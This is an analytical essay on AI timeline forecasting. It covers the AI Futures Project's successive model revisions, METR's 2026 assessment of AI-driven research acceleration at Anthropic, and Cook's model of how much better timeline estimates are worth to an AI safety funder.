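*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a forum writer called titotal, criticized the model part by part. The forecasters accepted several of its points and paid titotal $500. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media didn't closely match the path their model typically took to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They dropped an argument for the accelerating curve that relied on a difference between AI companies' public and internal models. They also agreed that their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was inconsistent with their forecast for time horizons, and that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model.

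They didn't accept the larger complaint about their method. In a later, fuller answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they defended their kind of futurism but said some of titotal's points had helped them build the model's replacement. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the old model.

A model like this can easily count one speed-up twice, and in August 2026 the team reported finding such an error in the newer model. They had assumed that AI progress was still only as fast as human researchers alone would have managed, when AI was already helping. Suppose that effective compute grew tenfold last year with AI's help, that it would have grown eightfold without it, and that the time horizon doubled three times. The correct ratio is three doublings per tenfold growth. A modeller who assumes eightfold growth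 will calculate 3.3 doublings per tenfold growth, and then apply that ratio to a forecast in which AI speeds up research. AI's help then brings the forecast date forward twice, once through the ratio and once through the faster research. The team corrected the error because AI's contribution was no longer negligible.

### A new model and the first update

The replacement model, released in December 2025, forecast a slightly easier milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate all coding.

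Lifland forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI earlier than this model did, and the Automated Coder a year and a half later. His two adjustments cut the gap between the milestones from about six years to about three.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons. METR's updated time horizon measurements showed a faster trend, and three new AI models had fit it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

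Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of Kokotajlo's total revision. No measurement determines the requirement, so another forecaster could have seen the same model and left it at three years.

The forecasters also gave some weight to the views of AI company researchers they respect, who were publicly and privately predicting automated AI research even sooner. The forecasters reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

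### Coding uplift

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying on time horizons alone. They pointed out that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so their simplest model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a constant rate. If *U* is the uplift and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

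$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U_{\text{Automated Coder}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives the following dates:

| Inputs | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
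| Kokotajlo's | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift now 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 for the Automated Coder | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the figure from the team's full model, which adds only a few months. People can therefore disagree about what full automation means and still get similar dates, which is the main attraction of using uplift instead of time horizons. The estimate of present uplift affects the date far more. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between these, and he also considered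 Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

The doubling time also comes mostly from Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 over seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The team lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Another rough calculation gave 3.6 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, which makes the date about six months later than 3.6 would.

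The team defends the surveys by arguing that people who always exaggerate by the same proportion will still report the right growth rate. This is correct if the proportion applies to the uplift's excess over 1, but Kokotajlo's figures suggest that the exaggeration may have grown. If the true uplift was 1.25 at first, as reported, and 2 in April, the excess doubled only twice in the seven months. With the same correction for Mythos, the doubling time would be a little over six months and the Automated Coder would arrive in late 2028.

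Others doubted that the surveys show much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long respondents spent on it. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report from February, had earlier considered a different staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR added that previous research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

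### Whether three methods agree independently

The third method uses revenue. The team fitted a curve relating AI companies' revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The forecaster guesses how much the leading company will be earning when it has an Automated Coder, then reads off the date when revenue reaches that level. If revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, as the team assumed, a guess that is ten times too low makes the date 14 to 17 months too early.

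Kokotajlo was struck that he had got "basically the same answer, independently" from time horizons, uplift and revenue. He had guessed the parameters without first working out what dates they implied, which is some evidence that he hadn't consciously aimed at a date.

But one person chose the parameters for all three methods, and the full versions use the same model of how fast computation and algorithms will grow, so an error in that model would make all three dates wrong. The data also overlap, since Anthropic's models and staff feature in all of them. In two of the methods, Kokotajlo had to choose the level that counts as an Automated Coder, guided by little except his sense of how close one is. The authors acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen those of the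 simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

If the errors of the three methods had a correlation of 0.8, the methods together would give about as much information as 1.15 independent ones. The agreement made Kokotajlo only slightly more confident, so any mistake here was small. A better test would have been for three people who hadn't discussed the question to each set the parameters for one method.

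### Allowing for unknown errors

Lifland and Halstead both moved their dates later than the model's output to allow for mistakes they couldn't identify. Lifland had also gone later than a model in 2025, when he preferred 2030 to its output of December 2028, and he now thought 2030 looked closer to right. He lengthened his forecast again in August 2026, but by less, because the newer model had been tested more. He also suspected that a shortage of good training data would slow progress more than the model assumed.

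Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time. In the model, an Automated Coder had a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The chance of arrival between the two dates stayed at about 20%, while the chance of arrival after January 2035 roughly doubled, from just over 10% to 20%.

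Halstead saw a reason for earlier dates in a preliminary study, where Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on problems with checkable answers. Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. But he also thought AI might become good at narrow technical work faster than it became truthful and reliable, which would delay progress because companies would be unable to hand over their coding. For the later step to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, he set a random upper limit on the length of each simulated run, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production. In a quarter of the runs, he also set a minimum of six months to allow for unforeseen delays.

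Such adjustments are harder to check than a growth rate. But because Halstead published his ten-point adjustment as well as the final curve, a reader who thinks he was too cautious can undo it.

### Grading *AI 2027* against events

The scenario contained enough dated predictions for the team to grade its own accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the team put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how they were averaged.

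The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures. One critic noticed that, by the team's own estimate, coding uplift had advanced at 17% of the predicted pace, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had kept the total up. The uplift figure was low partly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction at the time and later exceeded it.

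The scenario was less accurate about the events of 2026 than in its numerical predictions. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, and as far as the authors know that hasn't happened. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his August forecast one month earlier to reflect this, which seems about right for a test in which the forecasters chose the measures. The result does count in the forecasters' favour, because they had said the scenario was faster than they expected, and actual progress was somewhat slower than the scenario.

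### Evidence inside the companies

Most of the evidence so far was public or came from figures that Anthropic chose to release, but in the autumn of 2026 METR studied the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

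The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

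Unreleased models matter to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The internal models released to staff since then make that reading much harder to defend. Even outsiders who carefully extrapolated the public trend would have missed this.

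METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its broad conclusions freely, but wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

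Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a published summary can leave out. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

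Outsiders, then, mostly have to defer to the assessment. They have good reasons to trust METR, which took no payment for the work and said what it couldn't publish. But they can't replace a faulty input, as readers did with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, or judge whether they would have interpreted the unpublished data the same way. METR is also not a new source for these forecasts, because the AI Futures Project had relied on its time horizons all along.

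Better public tests may not fill the gap either. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change. They now focused on a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the team, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately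 slowed development. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Crediting AI with 80% of a 90% speed-up gives a similar figure, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. This is a much larger effect than making the staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computation for experiments, and faster programmers don't supply more of it. In Kokotajlo's August model, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4%. A speed-up of 1.7 put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although in August the same team had found the world behind the scenario on most others.

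The December 2025 model had put coding automation years later, largely because the forecasters had come to expect smaller speed-ups of this kind. If METR is right, they had moved that assumption in the wrong direction. In August, Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Greenblatt, who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kokotajlo would have been less surprised if he had given the staff surveys more weight relative to his colleagues' views.

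The team used several methods to get new dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on uplift | July or December 2027 |
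| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI that improves itself | During 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method may be unreliable, because with Kokotajlo's August parameters fewer than one run in 25 had a speed-up of 1.7 or more. The February date would therefore come from a small and unusual group of runs. A result this unlikely under the model could be chance, but the model may also be wrong in ways that make the matching runs a poor guide. The authors looked for an error in the model and reached no firm conclusion. They also found that requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates.

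Filtering on 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose someone had given a speed-up of that size a 4% chance, and thought an assessment like METR's was ten times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. She should now give it a 29% chance. To reach 50%, she would need the assessment to be 24 times as likely. Starting instead from METR's 1.4 for all developers, and crediting AI with the same 80%, gives a speed-up of about 1.3, within the range Greenblatt had expected. Much of the November revision therefore depends on preferring 1.9 to 1.4, and METR may prefer 1.9 partly because of the evidence outsiders can't see.

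Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but objects on other grounds. He argues that extra computation for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. This is different from faster growth in *training* computation, which METR had ruled out as a large part of the explanation. He adds that even a real AI speed-up is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect AGI late usually think that AI will struggle in other fields for lack of data, and METR's assessment doesn't address that. This objection doesn't affect the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but it removes much of the support for the 35% to 65%.

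In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that many of the revisions should have come months earlier, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. Anthropic had published its own estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's assessment. Someone who believed that estimate would have had little to revise in November, though whether it was reasonable to believe a company about its own progress before an outsider had checked is a separate question.

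### What the revisions reveal about resilience

Lifland has also kept an unusually candid record of his AGI medians and why he changed them, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026.

| Date | AGI median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Roughly Karnofsky's view, and a suspicion that people in AI safety lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
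| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the team's model, and high scores on research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | First results from the new model |

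News about AI explains only some of these seven changes, though a reader who saw only the dates might think each one was a response to a separate piece of news. The team's own models played a part in the last four, and in mid-2024 the people Lifland spent time with seem to have made his median as much as three years earlier.

From December 2024 to April 2026, his median typically moved by more than a year between published figures, first earlier, then later, then earlier again. The last figure was only about a year later than the first, so anyone who changed their plans each time would have done a lot of replanning for little net change. The November 2026 revision was different because it followed a large new body of evidence and all the authors revised their estimates in the same direction.

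A forecaster's confidence is a poor guide to how well an estimate will hold up as evidence arrives. In August the AI Futures Project felt "somewhat more confident" after improving its methods, but within three months its dates had moved by a year or more. The team had earlier been asked whether another year of data should narrow its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder would arrive. It replied that the uncertainty should narrow on average but could easily widen. If the date seemed to be getting later, the remaining probability would spread over more years, because growth in computation and research staff is likely to slow.

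The AI Futures Project's frequent revisions are little reason to trust it less than other forecasters, whose estimates also move. Metaculus' median has shifted by years, and Cotra's moved by ten years in a single step. A forecaster who publishes once every five years will appear steadier without knowing any more. Because the AI Futures Project records each change, a reader can measure how far its dates usually move and allow for at least that much movement in the next update. The reader can also see which assumption to watch, which is currently how much AI is already speeding up AI research. The people with the best evidence about this speedup work for the companies doing the research.

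## A calculation of what better estimates are worth to a funder

The AI Futures Project's dates have often moved by a year or more between updates. Whether a funder should care depends on how much more good her money would do if she knew which dates to believe. In December 2022, Cook tried to calculate this in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, for a funder who can't decide between two estimates of when AGI will arrive and has to choose how fast to spend. Estimate A has a median of 2027 and a middle half from 2025 to 2030. Estimate B, the Metaculus forecast at the time, has a median of 2039 and a middle half from 2030 to 2060. Money saved for the 2030s will probably come too late if A is right, while money spent in a hurry loses years of investment growth if B is right.

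### The spending model

Cook reused a model from two months earlier, published in Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), in which one funder controls all the money for reducing risks from AI. Each year she spends some of it on safety research and some on influence over how AI is developed, and invests the rest. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence fades, with a half-life of just under three years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve with the research and influence she has built up by the time it arrives.

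The score of a spending schedule is

$$U=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-0.02t}\,dt$$

where *p(t)* is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t* and *Q(t)* is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The last factor is a discount of 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work pointless first. A success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022. The discount lowers scores more when AGI comes late, so it makes sense to compare two schedules under the same estimate but not one schedule's scores under both.

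Cook found the best schedule for each estimate, then calculated how well it would do if the other estimate were right:

| Schedule | Score if A is right | Score if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for B | 0.178 | 0.172 |

These scores assume that AGI would have had a 10% chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022. In the October model, moving the median AGI arrival date from 2030 to 2040 cut the best spending rate for the rest of the decade from about 30% of capital a year to about 12%.

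A funder who was sure of B and learns that A is right raises her score by 20% if she switches schedules (0.213 against 0.178). One who was sure of A and learns that B is right gains 35%. The summary at the top of Cook's post wrongly attaches the larger gain to the switch to short timelines, giving 40% for that switch and 20% for the switch to medium ones. The detailed figures follow from the scores, and they fit Cook's other finding that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain, especially if AGI is hard to make safe.

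Changing one's credence in A by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing. As in the example from the Future Fund's commenter, the gain grows roughly with the square of the change in credence. (There are exceptions, since in places a small rise in credence pushes the best schedule a long way towards early spending.)

A funder who gives A and B equal credence has a median of 2030, and one who gives A only 25% has a median of 2033. In that range, a ten-point change in credence moves the median by about a year. Lifland's median typically moved by roughly that much between published figures, so most of those revisions would hardly have been worth reading for Cook's funder.

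### One source, two sources and a copy

Cook's four scores are enough to calculate what a single source of information is worth, if the funder can choose only between the two schedules. Spending on B's schedule when A is right costs her 0.035. Spending on A's schedule when B is right costs her 0.045. She should therefore switch to A's schedule when her credence in A exceeds

$$\frac{0.045}{0.035+0.045}\approx 0.56$$

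Suppose she starts at 50%. B's schedule is better, with an expected score of 0.175 against 0.170. If she could find out for certain which estimate is right, she would expect 0.5 × 0.213 + 0.5 × 0.172, or 0.1925. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.0175, a tenth of her present score. (Even this wouldn't tell her the date of AGI, only which of the two distributions to use.)

Suppose she can consult a forecaster who picks the right estimate 70% of the time. Half the time the forecaster says A, which raises her credence in A to 70%, and she switches to A's schedule and expects 0.1872. Otherwise her credence in A falls to 30%, and she stays with B's schedule and expects 0.1738. The average is 0.1805, so the forecaster is worth 0.0055.

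A second forecaster, equally good and fully independent, raises her expected score only to 0.1816. If the two agree on A, her probability of A rises to 84%, but she would have switched anyway. If they disagree, it returns to 50% and she uses B's schedule. The second forecaster therefore helps only when a disagreement stops her from switching, and adds about a fifth as much to her expected score as the first did.

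If the second forecaster repeats what the first one said, the expected score stays at 0.1805. A second forecaster who copies half the time and otherwise judges independently improves the score half as much as a fully independent one, provided the funder knows about the copying.

### What double counting costs

If she doesn't know that two opinions share a source, she can end up worse off than if she had never asked. Suppose her credence in A starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and a 70% forecaster says A. Multiplying by 7/3 brings her to even odds, and at 50% she should stay with B's schedule. Then she hears the same opinion from someone who got it from that forecaster. If she counts it as new evidence and multiplies by 7/3 again, she reaches 70% and switches to A's schedule, expecting a score of 0.187. But her evidence supports only 50%, at which A's schedule scores 0.170 and B's 0.175. The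 mistake lowers her expected score by 0.005, nearly as much as the forecaster was worth to the funder who started at 50%.

Before she hears the forecast, she should expect a 42% chance that the forecaster says A. Double counting does no harm when the forecaster says B, because she keeps B's schedule either way. The average loss is therefore 0.002. Even this small loss leaves her worse off than if she had not heard the forecast, because the forecast is worth nothing to someone starting at 30% even when counted correctly, since no single answer could move her past 56%.

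Double counting does harm only when it changes which schedule someone chooses. With a 70% forecaster counted twice, that can happen to people who start between 19% and 36% or between 75% and 88%. Someone who starts at 50% will end up with a credence that is too extreme, but she'll choose the same schedule.

The funder at 30% also shows why it can be a mistake to judge research by its first result. One forecaster is worth nothing to her, but two independent ones are worth 0.0023 together, because if both say A she is justified in moving to 70%. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984, in a fairly general model, that the first small amount of information has no marginal value. This is easiest to see when there are only a few possible actions, since a slight change in belief usually leaves the best one unchanged. Chade and Schlee (2000) point out in *Increasing Returns in the Value of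 Information* that any information that is useful at all must then bring increasing returns over some range. There are exceptions, and the result also depends on how one measures an amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that under one natural measure the returns diminish throughout.

### Which conclusions survive other numbers

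Cook ran the same comparison on a second model, in which the resource is a community's capacity (skills, people, trust) instead of money. People can build capacity up, or they can "crunch" by using it for work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. This may be closer to the choice a student or small team faces. A's schedule scores 0.134 if A is right and 0.148 if B is. B's schedule scores 0.113 if A is right and 0.217 if B is. Using up capacity too early is now a much worse mistake than using it too late, and the switching point rises from 56% to 77%.

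The table repeats the calculation for someone who starts at 50%, using both sets of scores.

| Information | Expected score, money | Expected score, capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| One forecaster, right 70% of the time | 0.1805 | 0.165 |
| The same forecaster and a copy, counted once | 0.1805 | 0.165 |
| The same forecaster and a copy, counted twice | 0.1805 | 0.162 |
| Two independent forecasters | 0.1816 | 0.167 |
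| Perfect information | 0.1925 | 0.1755 |

With the capacity scores, one forecaster alone is worth nothing, but adding a second independent one is worth something, so the money-score result that a second source adds less doesn't always hold. Double counting also hurts someone who starts at 50%, which it didn't with the money scores. Other results hold whatever the scores are. A known copy never adds anything, treating it as independent never helps on average, and a source that can't change the choice is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

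The switching point depends only on the ratio between the costs of the two mistakes. If both costs halved, the funder would switch at the same credence, but each piece of information in the table would be worth half as much.

Information would also be worth less if the funder could choose intermediate schedules, because she could hedge. Suppose the gain is proportional to the square of the change in credence, and a complete reversal gains about 0.04. At 50% credence, a well-chosen compromise then scores about 0.1825, and perfect information adds 0.010 instead of 0.0175.

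Cook also expected smaller gains in a version of the model that allows for uncertainty about nearly every input. In that version, the best fixed rate of spending was 4% to 6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. When one schedule does fairly well in many different scenarios, a funder gains less from knowing which scenario is the real one.

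*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a separate and much simpler model but agrees with Cook that shorter timelines call for faster spending. Its funder decides once a decade and can still use any leftover money after AGI. She should spend at most 3% a year if the median AGI date is around 2050, 5% if it is ten years away, and nothing for the first fifty years if it is a century away. These rates are so much lower than Cook's that his percentages should be treated as order-of-magnitude estimates at most.

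### The time that timeline research takes

So far the information has been free. Cook added a toy model, to be taken with "a massive grain of salt", of a person who must stop other work to study timelines. In a simple form, suppose AGI is *N* years away, the study takes *T* years, and afterwards the person gets *m* times as much done each year. The study was worthwhile if (*N* − *T*)*m* is at least *N*, which means

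$$T\le N\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Someone who goes from certainty in B to certainty in A multiplies her output by 1.2 but has only about five years left, so the study is worthwhile only if it takes no more than ten months. Someone who makes the opposite change multiplies her output by 1.35 and has about 17 years left, so the study could take more than four years and still be worthwhile. Cook's charts have the same asymmetry, though he hid results above two years because the model ignores the chance that AGI arrives during the study.

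These judgements are made in hindsight. Beforehand, a person doesn't know which way her credence will move, and its expected value afterwards has to equal its value now. Cook gives the example of someone at 60% who has a 25% chance of staying there, a 25% chance of falling to 20% and a 50% chance of rising to 80%. With the two money schedules, she is already following A's, so she would keep following it if she stayed at 60% or rose to 80%. All the value comes from the chance of falling to 20%. That chance raises her expected score by 4%, which would justify spending up to about five months of a remaining ten years.

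For a person at 50% with the same ten years, consulting the 70% forecaster is worth a little under four months of work. An independent second opinion is worth three weeks, while another forecast that rests on the first is worth nothing.

A large funder can pay someone else to do the study, so her limit is much higher. In one run of the October model, 10% more starting money, or $400 million, raised the score by 4.7%. At that rate, the 3% improvement from one forecaster is worth around $270 million to a funder with $4 billion, and a second independent forecaster adds about $50 million. The conversion is rough because that run started from a different score. But it explains how the Future Fund's offer of $1.5 million for an essay could be reasonable even if a researcher had good reason not to spend a year writing one.

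This calculation applies only to a funder who is undecided, and Cook doubted that most were. He thought the community was spending much less than even B's schedule called for, so spending more made sense whichever estimate was right. Cook and Corlouer put the actual rate at no more than 3% a year. A funder with a median of 2040 could have raised the score by 15%, without improving her timelines, by moving from a constant 4% a year to the best schedule. That is more than perfect information adds in the two-schedule example.

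### The guesses behind the scores

The October model has around 40 inputs that users can set. Cook chose the default values and said he had thought about each for "at least five minutes", though sometimes no longer than that. He assumed that roughly 15% of effective altruist donors' wealth was meant for AI safety, estimated this share at $4 billion or more, and used $4 billion as the starting budget. More than half of the donors' wealth had belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and was gone by the time Cook published his December post. Excluding it would proportionally reduce the starting budget to about $1.9 billion.

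Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out safety research the funder doesn't pay for. If outsiders do most of that research, her spending schedule matters little. The model also assumes that her spending can't delay AGI, which excludes much of what funders of AI policy hope to achieve.

One commenter examined the equations and thought the approach broadly right for someone who controls the whole budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to predict how other funders will react, which turns the calculation into a game that is much harder to solve. If she expects others to spend early, she might do more good by saving. Cook replied that people funding AI safety share a goal and can be treated as a single actor. They plausibly all want AI to be safe, but they disagree about timelines, which makes it less plausible to treat them as a single actor.

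The same commenter found mistakes large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. One affects the "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI that lets the funder spend part of her savings at once. The value of spending after the alarm depended on whether one counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars, which can't be right. Nobody should therefore rely on the October model's estimates that six months' warning raised the score by 36% and a year's warning by 56%. Those estimates had suggested that late, definite information could be worth far more than years of refining a distribution. Cook answered that the main results include no spending after the alarm, so the error doesn't affect his four scores.

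Other readers distrusted the advice to spend several times faster. One thought that lowering the bar for grants that much would clearly be a bad idea, and looked for what the model had missed. This reader suggested that donors might get a reputation for waste, or that there might be only so many projects worth funding, whereas in the model there is always another project only slightly worse than the last.

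### How the choice has changed since 2022

Four years without AGI are evidence for B over A. Curves fitted to Cook's quartiles give A a chance of nearly 40% of AGI by the end of 2026, and B about 10%. Someone who began with 50% credence in A and learned only that AGI hadn't arrived would now be at about 41%, and B's schedule would still be the better one. But people have learned a great deal else since then, and the Metaculus forecast that supplied B had moved to 2032 by March 2026. A funder today is more likely to be choosing between that date and the AI Futures Project's much earlier ones, and someone would have to run the model again to find out what that choice is worth.

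The funding has changed even more. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders who together expect to give about $1.9 billion this year, though some grants may appear twice. That is nearly half the capital Cook's funder started with. Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over half the total, so assuming a single funder is still a fair first approximation. But the OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million and has its own priorities.

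Far more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, but 15% of the founders' pledge would be about $17 billion. Cook's model represents the sudden arrival of new donors poorly, because it assumes that money grows in proportion to what the funder already has. If new donors are about to arrive, saving this year's money for next year makes less sense, whatever the AI timeline.

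*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* used this argument to urge shareholders in AI companies to give early. One reader replied that donors will know more in a year, and gave an example with invented numbers. A donor thinks $1 for her favourite project today does as much good as $1.70 for it next year. But she may find a better project by then, so $1.40 that she can give to any project next year is worth as much to her as $1.70 committed to her current favourite. She should therefore wait if she expects a return above 40%, rather than the 70% she would need if she couldn't switch projects. Others answered that donors learn largely from what their grants achieve, so waiting also slows their learning.

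The largest funder may now be limited by grantmakers' time rather than money. Coefficient Giving's staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that as their timelines shortened, they put more effort into filling gaps for which they had received no good applications. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging proposals, and they closed an open call for applications to make room for it. Timelines did change a decision, but it was about how to use grantmakers' time, which Cook's model of money doesn't include.

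## The dispute over whether better estimates would change decisions

Shorter timeline estimates led Coefficient Giving's staff to change how they use their time, but that doesn't show that more accurate estimates would change much else. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates instead of trying to settle whether timelines are short or long.

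Ord starts by noting that well-informed people still disagree about timelines, and that many are very uncertain themselves. He expects this uncertainty to last until the events are almost here, when only blunt, hasty responses will be possible. He concludes that people have to act while they are still uncertain, and that their plans should take both early and late dates seriously.

Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years after he wrote. He warns policymakers against treating such a wide range as permission to pick the date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as though it won't erupt, even though experts find that credible too.

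The AI Futures Project's November revision fits Ord's claim that the uncertainty will clear up late, if at all, because anyone who believed the new dates had little more than a year to respond.

Ord thinks the late part of the range matters because the world will have changed by then. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want. He therefore recommends less work tailored to today's politics and less time spent following AI news. He also wants people to avoid statements that would discredit them if transformative AI comes late.

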